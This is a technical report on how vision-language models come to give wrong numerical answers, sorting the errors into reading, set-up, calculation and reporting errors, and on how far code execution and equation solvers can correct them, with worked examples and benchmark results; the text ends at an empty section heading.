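# Code Execution and Equation Solvers as Remedies for Wrong Numbers from Vision-Language Models

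## How a model that sees images comes to give a wrong number

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Research papers also call it a multimodal large language model. People give these models photographs of homework, screenshots of charts, scanned accounts and circuit diagrams, and often ask a question whose answer is a number. Sometimes the number is wrong, and users usually can't tell from the wording of the reply.

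Some remedies use ordinary software to do the calculation. The model either writes a short program, usually in Python, for a computer to run, or writes equations for a solver to solve. The calculation is then exact, but whether this corrects a wrong answer depends on where the mistake arose, which can be at any of several points between the picture and the reply.

### From pixels to words

Most current vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this arrangement in a widely used family of open models.

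The encoder is a neural network that cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers summarising what is there. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches down to a 16 by 16 grid, which leaves 256 vectors, each standing for a square 56 pixels wide. A whole axis label can fit inside one of those squares. The language model therefore receives vectors from a chart, not characters such as "431". It has been trained to recover the characters from the vectors, and it usually succeeds when the print is clear.

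Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short groups of digits, and each token has its own vector. The connecting network converts the image vectors into the same format. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model of the Qwen family, these vectors then enter the language model's input like the vector of any other token. The language model therefore receives the picture as a series of extra tokens next to the question.

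The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image vectors v, the question q and everything it has written so far. The software picks a token, either the likeliest one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these models, sets out the same loop. The probability of a whole answer t₁ … tₙ is therefore a product:

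P(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = P(t₁ | v, q) × P(t₂ | v, q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | v, q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The digits of a numerical answer come out of this loop in the same way as the words around them.

### Why the arithmetic is a prediction

A pocket calculator follows a procedure that gives the correct digit for every input it accepts, while a language model working alone gives the digit that its training makes most likely. For short, common sums, that digit is almost always correct. Long or unusual numbers are harder, partly because of how the model produces text.

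One cause of wrong numbers is the order in which the model writes digits. Schoolbook addition runs from right to left, because each column may carry into the next, but the model writes from left to right. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000, so changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer. A model that answers straight away must write that first digit before any of the others.

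Another cause is the way numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left, so the units digit has its own token in 1234567 (123, 456, 7) but shares one in 123456 (123, 456). In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several 2025 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking only for the answer. GPT-5 did noticeably better when the length was a multiple of three. Tokenisation can't be the only cause, though, because models that split numbers into single digits misaligned the two numbers even more often.

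Such misalignments, together with carry errors in borderline columns (a column sum of 9 that triggered a carry, or a sum of 10 that did not), accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carry errors behaved roughly like independent events. If the model makes one with probability p at each of n borderline columns, it gets the whole sum right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 15 borderline columns, a typical number for 75-digit operands, that probability is about 86%.

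Multiplication has more steps, so models fail at it sooner. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplications as typed text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They measured difficulty by load, which is the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, or 16 for 47 × 36. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 50% accuracy at a load a little above 50, roughly a three-digit number times a four-digit one. They did so with both typed numerals and pictures of numerals, so the weakness was mostly in the multiplying. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to drop only around 360, which means two ten-digit numbers, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

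The wrong products tend to look reasonable. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) ran 16,991 multiplications through several small models. Qwen3.5-2B got only 56.4% of them right, yet its wrong answers missed the true product by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still odd or even as it should be 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. The model seems to approximate the product well but produce the exact digits unreliably. A user who checks the result against a rough estimate will not catch errors of this size.

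Much less of this applies to the best models today. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached 98.5% accuracy on four-digit multiplication with ten examples in the prompt. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models on 220 long sums and products on 31 October 2026, allowing up to 32,768 tokens of output and mostly setting reasoning to high. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three made no mistakes on products of numbers up to 20 digits long and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored between 149 and 199, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 121.

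A strong current model with time to work will rarely miscalculate a percentage from a bar chart. Errors are more likely with smaller models, answers given without any working, and long calculations. Even a strong model's errors can be hard to spot, as GPT-6.1 Sol gave its three wrong sums as finished answers in the same form as its correct ones. A high score on a sample also doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next input. Mohsenvand proved that when each step of a calculation can draw on the steps before it, as in written-out reasoning, no finite set of tests can certify the model on inputs of every length.

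### Four kinds of error

A model needs more than correct arithmetic to give the right number. For example, it might be shown a bar chart of a company's sales, with the value printed above each bar (376 for 2024 and 431 for 2025), and asked, "By what percentage did sales grow?" The correct working is (431 − 376) ÷ 376 = 0.1463, or 14.6%. Here are four ways the model could get this wrong.

| Kind of error | What happens | Answer given |
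|---|---|---|
| Reading error | The model takes the label 431 for 481 | 27.9% |
| Set-up error | It reads both labels correctly but divides the rise by the 2025 value, 55 ÷ 431 | 12.8% |
| Calculation error | It has the right values and the right formula but writes 55 ÷ 376 = 0.1436 | 14.4% |
| Reporting error | The calculation gives 0.1463, but the reply has the wrong unit | 0.15% |

A reading error is a wrong value, symbol, count or label taken from the image. Attaching a correct number to the wrong thing is also a reading error, for instance swapping the values of two bars or two sides of a triangle. A set-up error is a wrong formula, equation, unit or choice of quantities despite a correct reading. A calculation error is a wrong result from correct values and a correct equation. A reporting error is a final answer that differs from the calculated result in its unit or rounding, or that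 gives the value of a different variable.

Running the calculation in Python reliably removes only the third of these mistakes from the table. If the program contains 481, its arithmetic is correct, but it still returns 27.9%. Reporting errors can occur even when the model uses a tool. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code for its additions, some of the remaining errors came from the model miscopying the code's result.

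Researchers divide errors in slightly different ways. The published division closest to the one used here is in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which has perception, reasoning and calculation errors, plus "inconsistency" errors, where the final answer contradicts the steps before it. *MMErroR* (2026), a test of whether models can diagnose faulty reasoning, splits what this report calls a set-up error into two categories, one for a wrong law or formula and one for a misunderstood question.

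The line between reading and set-up is the hardest to draw. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) draws it between perception, which is recognising what the diagram contains, including the physical or geometric principle it depicts, and reasoning, which is choosing how to combine those elements. In the sales example, mistaking the 2024 bar for the 2025 bar is a reading error, while identifying both bars correctly and then comparing 2025 with 2023 is a set-up error. Both produce the same kind of wrong number, so one often has to see the working to tell them apart.

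### What counts as a hallucinated answer

Here, a hallucinated answer is a number stated as fact that the image, the question or correct calculation does not support. All four answers in the table fit this definition. An openly approximate reply, such as "about 15%, judging by the height of the bars", is not hallucinated if the estimate is reasonable.

Many authors use "hallucination" more narrowly. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to output that is inconsistent with the visual content. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also includes contradictions of established world knowledge. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), an early and widely used test of mathematics with pictures, defines hallucination as bringing in incorrect facts that are not in the image or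 the question, and counts wrong calculations separately. Jaiswal and colleagues, by contrast, list "hallucinated intermediate computations" among calculation errors.

The choice of definition affects how results compare. Under MathVista's definition, the 14.4% in the table is a miscalculation, not a hallucination. A tool that corrected many such answers would therefore leave the measured hallucination rate unchanged, though it would appear to fix hallucinations under the broad definition.

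### Ways of working out the answer

In chain of thought, a model writes out its reasoning step by step in words and does the arithmetic itself. This helps because each step becomes input for the next, so the model doesn't have to produce the whole result at once. However, it can require many tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found reasoning models using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

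Program of thought is reasoning written as a program, whose execution by an interpreter (the software that runs the code) gives the answer. For the sales chart it could be as short as this:

```
old, new = 376, 431
print(100 * (new - old) / old)
```

In an early case from Lu and colleagues, separate software extracted the text from a picture of a table of laps driven. GPT-4 was given that text and wrote a few lines of Python to find the most frequent value.

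Code execution means running such a program outside the model and returning the output to it. If the program isn't run and the model fills in the output itself, it is still predicting digits. The code normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited time, memory and access, so that faulty or malicious code can do little damage.

An equation solver is software that finds the values of the unknowns in equations. If a triangle's angles are x, 2x and x + 20 degrees, the model can pass on x + 2x + (x + 20) = 180 and get back x = 40. Some solvers use algebra to find exact answers. Others search numerically for a value that fits closely enough, which is often the only option for equations such as cos x = x.

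### The problems people bring

*A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a model must extract from a picture into basic elements such as points and axes, relations such as "parallel" or "in the same row", and quantities such as lengths and units. Problems vary a lot in how much of each they require and in how much work they leave for a calculator.

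A picture of typeset or handwritten mathematics contains the equation itself, so the set-up is largely done, and the danger is that the model loses a minus sign or misreads an exponent. Photographs add the problems of blur, glare and awkward angles. In geometry problems, much of the information is in the figure, as marks for equal sides or right angles, and the model has to find the theorem that connects them.

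To answer a question about a chart or table, the model must match values to the correct axis, legend entry, row or column. The arithmetic that follows is often short. Finance questions usually combine a table with surrounding text, and although the arithmetic is also simple, the model has many chances to pick the wrong year or overlook a note that the figures are in thousands. In physics and circuit problems, the model must read forces, angles or resistances from a diagram, choose the right law and often solve several equations together, so these problems are well suited to a solver.

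Counting and measuring tasks, such as counting the screws on a table or reading a ruler, require hardly any calculation. An interpreter given the wrong count will return it unchanged. Code can help with these tasks only if it works on the image itself, for example by enlarging a crowded corner so that the model can recount the objects in it.

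## How code execution and equation solving are added, and what they can guarantee

A language model only produces text, so it can't run a program or a solver on its own. The software around the model, called a harness, offers it tools, runs the calls it writes and returns the results.

Most of this section uses one example, a photographed worksheet about pencils in boxes. Each small box holds a pencils, and each large box holds b. Seven small and three large boxes contain 33 pencils, while one small and ten large boxes contain 43. The worksheet shows this as two equations, 7a + 3b = 33 and a + 10b = 43, and the task is to find a and b.

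### The loop between model and sandbox

The harness first sends the model the photograph, the question and instructions that list the available tools and the format for calling each one. The model reads the image and writes a rationale, a short explanation in words of what it is about to do. Then it writes a program:

```
from sympy import symbols, solve
a, b = symbols("a b")
print(solve([7*a + 3*b - 33, a + 10*b - 43], [a, b]))
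```

SymPy is a free Python library for algebra. It treats each expression in the list as equal to zero, so the first one stands for 7a + 3b = 33. By this point the model has already read the problem and set up the equations, so any mistake in either step is already in the code.

The model ends the program with an agreed marker, the stop signal. When the marker appears, the harness halts the model, which would otherwise predict the program's output itself. The harness extracts the program, runs it in the sandbox and appends the real output, `{a: 3, b: 4}`, to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, either with another program or with its answer.

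Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaApollo*, write the loop as a formula. If pₜ is everything the model receives at turn t, oₜ is what it writes and fₜ is the feedback from the sandbox, the next input is

pₜ₊₁ = (pₜ, oₜ, fₜ)

The loop ends when the model gives an answer in a marked form or reaches a limit on turns, four in their experiments. *VisTIRA* (Khaki, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same loop to photographed mathematics problems.

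If the program crashes, the harness appends the error message instead, and the model can try to repair the code. This helps with a misspelt function name but not with a misread coefficient, because a program with the wrong number still runs without an error.

Sandboxes differ in what they keep between calls. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) gave 15 models access to SageMath, an open-source algebra system. Each call ran in a fresh interpreter with two processor cores, 4 GB of memory, a 45-second time limit and no network connection. Programs that relied on a variable from an earlier call therefore crashed. This was the typical cause of 664 of the 2,547 program errors. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a sandbox that keeps variables available between turns by using one session for the whole problem, then destroys the session.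 The sandbox in *CodeDance* (2025) discards the partial changes of a failed run and returns to the last successful step.

The program can also output an image. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) distinguishes systems whose program produces the final answer from systems whose program produces a new view of the image, such as a crop, for the model to reason about. In the basic setting of *VLM-in-Sandbox* (2026), every image the code generates is added to the conversation and stays visible in all later turns.

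The harness can pass the program's result straight to the user, or the model can write the final reply. The second option lets the model detect an absurd result, but it also introduces the risk that the model miscopies the result.

### ViperGPT, an early version

In an earlier form of this approach, *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the question but not the image. Codex also received a list of functions, such as one that finds every object with a given name, and wrote one complete Python program. When the program ran, its functions called separate vision models to examine the image.

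One question was how many muffins each child in a photograph could have for it to be fair. The program searched for muffins and children, then divided the number of muffins by the number of children, discarding any remainder. The detector found eight muffins and two children, so the answer was 4.

Surís and colleagues describe this design as faithful by construction, because the answer comes from the steps in the program. A user can inspect the 8 and the 2 and find the step that caused a wrong answer. A faithful answer can still be wrong. If the detector had missed one muffin, the same program would have returned 3 with no warning.

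ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, a test of multi-step questions about photographs. BLIP-2, the vision-language model it used for simpler sub-questions, scored 44.7% alone, and the best GQA-trained model listed in the paper scored 72.1%. GQA mainly tests the ability to combine visual steps, so the 3.4-point gain over BLIP-2 is weak evidence about arithmetic.

Codex had to write the whole program before any model had processed the image, and this was the main limitation. In the current loop, the model that writes the code also receives the image and can revise its program based on the output.

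### Calculators, Python and solvers

The calculation tools given to models vary a lot in how much of the work they do. *MuSEAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offered a model two of them. Its calculator accepts only numbers, brackets, powers and the four basic operations, and returns either a number or an error such as "Division by zero". It can evaluate (33 × 10 − 3 × 43) ÷ (7 × 10 − 3 × 1), which is 3, but the model has to work out for itself that this expression gives the unknown *a*.

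The equation solver sends a question in ordinary language to WolframAlpha, an online mathematics service, which can return one solution, several solutions or a message that it found no good result. WolframAlpha first has to interpret the wording, so the problem can also be set up incorrectly at this step. With SymPy, the equations are written in the code, so anyone can check exactly what the software solved.

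SymPy and WolframAlpha can solve equations symbolically, using algebra, while SciPy solves them numerically. Free-form Python gives the model access to all of these, along with loops, tables and image processing. It is the most flexible option and also leaves the most room for bugs.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What the tool returns | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | An expression containing only numbers | One number | All the algebra |
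| Free Python | A program | Whatever the program prints | Choose a method and write working code |
| Symbolic solver | Equations with unknowns | Exact solutions where it can find them | Set up the equations and choose among the solutions |
| Numerical solver | Equations and usually a starting guess | An approximate solution | Set up the equations, choose the guess and check that the search succeeded |

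### When the calculation is exact

Python stores whole numbers exactly at any length, so it can correctly compute the 75-digit sums on which models make mistakes. But by default it stores decimals as floating-point numbers, which are binary fractions with about 16 significant digits. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. As a result, Python computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, and a test of whether the sum equals 0.3 fails.

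Floating-point rounding error is far too small to matter for a percentage from a bar chart, but it can matter when a program tests two results for equality, subtracts nearly equal numbers or rounds at a boundary. For example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 in floating point, and Python rounds 2.675 to 2.67 because the stored value is slightly below 2.675.

Exact fractions avoid the problem. Python's fractions module and SymPy can both store 1/10 and 2/10 as pairs of whole numbers and add them to get 3/10. The program has to use fractions from the start, though. If it contains `1/3*x`, Python turns 1/3 into a floating-point number before SymPy receives it.

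When an equation has several solutions, a numerical search usually returns only one, and which one depends on where the search starts. The cubic x³ − 2x + 1 = 0, which Zhou and colleagues give as a typical task for SymPy, has the exact roots 1, (−1 + √5)/2 and (−1 − √5)/2.

If the solver returns more than one solution, the model then has to choose the one that fits the problem. For example, if a rectangle has an area of 40 and is 3 longer than it is wide, its width w satisfies w(w + 3) = 40. The solver returns 5 and −8. Both solve the equation, but only 5 can be a width, so picking −8 would be an error.

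Other systems have no solution. If a + b = 10 and 2a + 2b = 30, SymPy returns an empty list. The ordinary linear solver in NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, stops with an error. NumPy's least-squares routine instead returns a = b = 7, a best approximate fit that satisfies neither equation. An empty list is more useful here, because worksheets rarely include impossible problems and the model has most likely misread the question.

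If the second equation were 2a + 2b = 20, it would only repeat the first, and SymPy would return a = 10 − b. SymPy's algebraic routine raises an error on cos x = x, while a numerical solver finds x ≈ 0.739.

### An exact answer to the wrong equations

Suppose the model overlooks the 10 in "10b" and reads the worksheet's second equation as a + b = 43. The program now solves

7a + 3b = 33
a + b = 43

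Subtracting three times the second equation from the first leaves 4a = −96, so a = −24 and b = 67. The solver's answer is exact. Because both values are whole numbers, they look like the intended solution to a school problem.

A common way to check a solution is to substitute it back into the equations. Here 7 × (−24) + 3 × 67 = 33 and −24 + 67 = 43, so the check passes, but it uses the misread equations in the program. The solution doesn't satisfy the equation on the worksheet, where the left side would be −24 + 670 = 646 instead of 43, but the program doesn't contain that equation.

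A different check in the program, requiring both values to be positive, would catch the mistake, because a box can't hold −24 pencils. The program would stop with an error, the harness would append the error to the text, and the model could look at the photograph again.

Requiring positive answers doesn't catch every misreading. If the model reads 43 as 48, the solver returns a = 186/67 ≈ 2.78 and b = 303/67 ≈ 4.52. Both are positive, but the number of pencils in a box must be whole. The equation 7a + 3b = 33 has only one solution in positive whole numbers, a = 3 and b = 4, so requiring positive whole numbers would catch every misreading of the second equation that changes the answer. This puzzle happens to allow this check, but if a and b were prices, 2.78 and 4.52 would look ordinary.

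### How much perfect calculation can add

The same reasoning gives a limit on what a calculation tool can achieve. Let r be the probability that the model reads the image correctly, s the probability that it then sets up the problem correctly, and c the probability that it calculates correctly. Leave reporting errors aside for now. If the three are independent and the answer is right only when all three succeed, then

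accuracy without a tool = r × s × c

A perfect calculator replaces c with 1, so accuracy rises to r × s. The gain is the difference:

gain = r × s − r × s × c = r × s × (1 − c)

With illustrative values of r = 0.8 and s = 0.9, accuracy rises to 72%, leaving 28% of answers wrong, however well the model calculates on its own. The gain is 21.6 percentage points (from 50.4%) if the model calculates correctly 70% of the time, but only 3.6 points (from 68.4%) if it already calculates correctly 95% of the time.

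Better reading would help the second model more than perfect arithmetic would. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9, with c still at 0.95, would add about 8.6 points.

Using a real tool can also fail, because the model has to write working code and report the result correctly. Let x be the probability that it does both, given a correct reading and set-up. The gain becomes r × s × (x − c), so the tool helps only when x is greater than c. The next table keeps r = 0.8 and s = 0.9, and all its numbers are again illustrative.

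| Calculates correctly without a tool (c) | Accuracy without a tool | Gain if code always works (x = 1) | Gain if code works 97% of the time (x = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50.4% | +21.6 points | +19.4 points |
| 95% | 68.4% | +3.6 points | +1.4 points |
| 99% | 71.3% | +0.7 points | −1.4 points |

There is good evidence that x is below 1, though it comes from problems given as text. In tests by Snopov and Magai, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 31 program errors in 435 calls to SageMath (about 7%), while DeepSeek 3.2 produced 459 in 1,549 (about 30%). A model can still solve a problem by trying again after a failed call, but the chance that the next call worked ranged from 16% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for the best models.

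Every model in that study still solved more of the 133 research-level problems with tools, with an average gain of 9.7 points, although the tools also included one for looking up documentation. Models working without tools solved four problems that no model solved with them.

Small models can get no benefit from tools. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on seven sets of competition mathematics problems, before any training in tool use. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 8.77% both with and without tools, while the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 10.82% to 13.49% with them. Competition problems mostly test finding the right method, so a low s probably explains much of this.

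### Where the formula breaks down

The assumption of independence is convenient but not quite true, because difficult pictures often come with difficult problems. A cluttered engineering diagram is hard to read and may also require a long calculation, whereas a clean bar chart is easy to read and requires little calculation.

This lowers the gain. Suppose half the problems are easy, with r = 0.95 and c = 0.95, and half are hard, with r = 0.65 and c = 0.45. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.7, and s is still 0.9, but perfect calculation now adds 18.2 points instead of 21.6, because many of the miscalculated problems were also misread. The formula gives the correct ceiling if researchers measure c only on problems that the model has read and set up correctly, and use the share of such problems as r × s.

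A model can also make an error and still be marked correct. If it reads a sales figure of 431 as 432, the growth from 376 comes out as 14.9% instead of 14.6%, which a scorer that allows answers within 5% of the true value will accept. On a multiple-choice test, the model can reach the right option by guessing or by picking the one nearest its wrong result. Part of the accuracy gain attributed to a tool may therefore come from the answer format.

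Adding a tool can change r and s, so the ceiling of r × s × (1 − c) applies only to a tool that does nothing but calculate. Having to write `sales_2024 = 376` may make the model match each value to its label more carefully. It may also make the matching less careful, if the model starts writing code before it has fully examined the image. A program that enlarges or sharpens part of the image, as with Google's Agentic Vision feature, can improve reading directly.

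### Checks a program can add

A program can test its own inputs and results before it returns anything, but each test catches only certain errors. Substitution could not detect that the pencil equation was misread, but it is good at catching mistakes in solving. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x² − x − 6 = 0, whose roots are 3 and −2. Substituting −2 into the original equation gives 2 = −2, so the program can reject that root. It can also reject the result of a numerical search that stopped in the wrong place.

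A program that stores a unit with every quantity can prevent some set-up errors. It can reject an attempt to add a length to an area, and it can convert centimetres to metres automatically. It can't detect a wrong choice between two quantities of the same kind, such as dividing the rise in sales by the 2025 figure instead of the 2024 figure, because both calculations give a percentage.

A program can easily check whether an answer falls within a plausible range, such as 0 to 1 for a probability, and this catches some reading errors. The check misses any error that produces a number within the range. The misread sales chart in the previous section gave growth of 27.9%, which is high but possible for a company. A range that is too narrow can also reject correct answers, for example if the program assumes that profits are never negative.

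The best checks use information that appears twice in the image. If a table lists 120, 85 and 43 with a printed total of 248, the program can add the rows and compare the result with that total. If the model misread 85 as 35, the sum would be 198, and the mismatch would expose the error. The angles of a triangle and the slices of a pie chart can be checked in a similar way because their totals are known in advance.

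Where the image has no such redundancy, the model can read it a second time, perhaps from an enlarged crop. It can also redraw the figure from the extracted data and compare it with the original. Two independent readings that are each right 80% of the time would both be wrong only 4% of the time, and would agree on the same wrong value even less often. But two readings by the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a smudged 3 that looks like an 8 the first time will probably look like an 8 again.

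A failed check also doesn't locate the error. After getting a = −24, the model might reread the worksheet, or it might drop the minus sign and report 24. Zhou and colleagues instruct the model to correct itself if the program's output disagrees with its reasoning. This helps when the arithmetic was wrong, but does harm if the reasoning was right and the code contains a misread number.

### Pelican: testing claims about the image

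Programs can also check an answer after the model has given it. *Pelican* (Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran, 2024) turns a vision-language model's answer into a claim about the image and tests each part of the claim. For the claim that the dog on the right is brown, for example, it checks whether there is a dog, which dog is on the right, and what colour that dog is.

Object detectors first list the relevant objects in the image and their locations. GPT-4o then writes Python code for each sub-claim. The code can count entries in this list, crop an object from the image or query another vision-language model. Finally, GPT-4o evaluates the results and rewrites the original answer if they contradict it.

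Sahu and colleagues tried this on answers from five models. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, the share of answers graded as hallucinated fell from 74% to 50% for mPlug-OWL, the weakest of the five, but only from 41% to 38% for LLaVA-v1.6, the strongest. Hallucination here means only a statement that doesn't match the picture, so the test is mainly about reading the image.

The counting part of another test, MME, shows more clearly where the improvement came from. The four weaker models scored between 48 and 88 out of 200 before correction and between 142 and 153 after it. Their original ability hardly affected their corrected scores, presumably because the detectors and the second model were now doing the counting. LLaVA-v1.6 rose from 155 to 172, but its scores for colour and for whether an object exists each fell by 10 points.

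The check is therefore only as reliable as its tools. Sahu and colleagues report that the detectors often missed very small objects or found things that weren't there. GPT-4o sometimes shortened "bath towel" to "towel", and the detectors then failed to find it. Some of the generated code also crashed, so the system tried up to three times to write it. When the tools gave conflicting evidence, the system could reject a true claim or accept a false one.

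## Diagnostic tests that separate misreading from miscalculation

A perfect calculator corrects a wrong answer only when the model read the problem and set it up correctly but miscalculated. An overall accuracy score doesn't show how many errors are of this kind. To find out, researchers either present the same problem in several forms that require different skills, or collect wrong answers and label the cause of each.

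### The same equations as text and as pictures

In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve Visual Math Equations?*, Choudhury, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of equations with two unknowns and put them into images in three forms. In the text form, the image contains an ordinary equation such as 7a + 3b = 33. In another form, icons replace the letters, so the model sees a 7 next to an apple and a 3 next to a banana. In the hardest form, the image shows seven apples and three bananas instead of the numerals 7 and 3, so the model has to count them.

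The problems were otherwise simple. The equations used only addition, the coefficients ran from 1 to 10, and every solution was a whole number. Each form had 1,000 problems, and an answer counted as correct only if every unknown was right. The six models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Choudhury and colleagues also tried two reasoning models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem at length before answering.

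| Form of the equations | Six models, chain of thought | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | over 97% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Icons with numerals | about 64% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Repeated icons to count | under 12% | 36.5% | 43.1% |

The algebra is equally hard in every row, so the fall in accuracy comes from the pictures. (Khaki and colleagues also compare text with images, in work covered later with the training experiments.)

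Most of the fall comes from counting. In a separate test, the models only had to count the icons in a single equation:

| Icons to count | Counted correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 74% |
| 6 to 10 | 40% |
| 11 to 15 | 20% |
| 16 to 20 | 9% |

Most of the 11,998 examples had between 6 and 15 icons, and overall counting accuracy was about 33%. Each problem has two equations, so if the counts were independent, a model would get both right about 11% of the time. The six models scored close to that on the hardest form, which suggests that miscounting explains nearly all of their failures there.

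The result for icons with numerals is more puzzling. All six models could solve the equations as text, and two of them, tested separately on naming the icons, were right more than 90% of the time. Yet the six managed only 64% when they had to do both. Choudhury and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining skills, and they take the reasoning models' results as further support. Those results do support the point about counting, which remained hard for the reasoning models, at 41.0% for o4-mini and 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They don't support the explanation about combining skills, because o4-mini named the icons correctly 90.1% of the time and solved 90.4% of these problems, so it seems to have lost almost nothing by doing both at once.

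### Which of these failures a solver could remove

One published response comes from the same pair of equations as the pencil worksheet above, with apples and bananas as the unknowns. Gemini 2.0 Flash counted six apples instead of seven in the first equation and nine bananas instead of ten in the second. It therefore solved

6a + 3b = 33
a + 9b = 43

and answered a = 56/17 (about 3.29) and b = 75/17 (about 4.41). SymPy would have returned the same fractions. Along the way the model tried a = 3 and b = 5, found that they didn't fit the second equation, and went back to the fractions instead of recounting. The whole-number check from the pencil example would have caught the mistake. Choudhury and colleagues found that most of the failures they inspected began with a wrong coefficient like this.

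In systems with three equations and three unknowns, the algebra itself became a problem. Accuracy fell from 98% to 70% on text equations and from 64% to 35% on icons with numerals.

The previous section's formula roughly shows how much a solver could have helped. Accuracy without a tool is r × s × c, so dividing it by c gives the accuracy with perfect calculation. If every error on the text equations was a calculation error, c is 0.98 with two unknowns and 0.70 with three.

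| Problem | Accuracy without a solver | Estimated ceiling with a perfect solver |
|---|---|---|
| Text, two unknowns | 98% | 100% |
| Icons with numerals, two unknowns | 64% | 65% |
| Repeated icons, two unknowns | under 12% | about 12% |
| Text, three unknowns | 70% | 100% |
| Icons with numerals, three unknowns | 35% | 50% |

Some of the errors on text equations were probably misread digits, which would make the gains from a solver smaller. A solver could still help a lot with three unknowns, but it would hardly help with two, and it can't correct a miscounted row of apples. The large gains are also for models from 2024 and early 2025. Today's strongest models rarely make mistakes even in much longer calculations, so a solver would help them less on problems of this size.

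### Sorting the errors of current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of errors for recent models. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with images. Kelly and colleagues gave each question six times to each of 18 models, without search or code execution. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts.

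The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers, spread over 1,492 model-question pairs. For each pair, Claude Fable 5.2 received one wrong answer, the question, the correct answer and any image, and chose a main cause. Kelly and colleagues then assumed that the model's other wrong answers to that question had the same cause.

By this method, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31% of the total, and miscounting made up 23%. In 173 of the 303 pairings with a counting error, the answer was off by only one or had a single wrong element.

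The labels are approximate. Kelly and colleagues spot-checked them but had no human annotators validate them, and the judge, Claude Fable 5.2, was also one of the models under test. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise, it chose the same cause for 84% of the pairings and put the share of perception errors at 72%. That agreement is reassuring, but both judges may have made the same guesses, because when a model replies only "7" and the answer is 8, a judge has little to go on except the type of question.

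The comparison of reasoning levels doesn't depend on these labels, and it points the same way. Kelly and colleagues ran the models at low and high reasoning effort, which changes how much they work through before answering. They measured reliability strictly, as the chance of getting all 16 attempts right when a model answers four versions of a question four times each. Here is how much high effort added on average:

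| Type of question | Gain in reliability from high effort |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, given as text | +19.6 points |
| Reading text and symbols in images | +5.7 points |
| Reading charts and graphs | +5.0 points |
| Counting objects | +1.9 points |

The arithmetic figure is uncertain because it comes from only three groups of questions, but other text tasks, such as sorting and rearranging letters, gained more than 20 points. More reasoning can help a model correct a mistake in a procedure, but it seems to help much less when the model has miscounted the objects.

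Small models made most of the 132 errors in simple text procedures. Forty-two of the 132 were reporting errors, in which the response worked out the correct result but then gave a different final answer.

The 73% figure for misreading may not hold in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had answered wrongly, and few of the questions with images require much calculation. A set of long physics problems would produce more set-up and calculation errors. The finance questions in FinMMR, a test covered in the next section, also involve more calculation.

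*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives a second breakdown, of 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks about intuitive judgements of images. Errors in perception accounted for 53% of the failures, errors in inferring something not directly visible for 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning for 5%. The tasks aren't about numbers, so this is only indirect support.

### When the figure is missing

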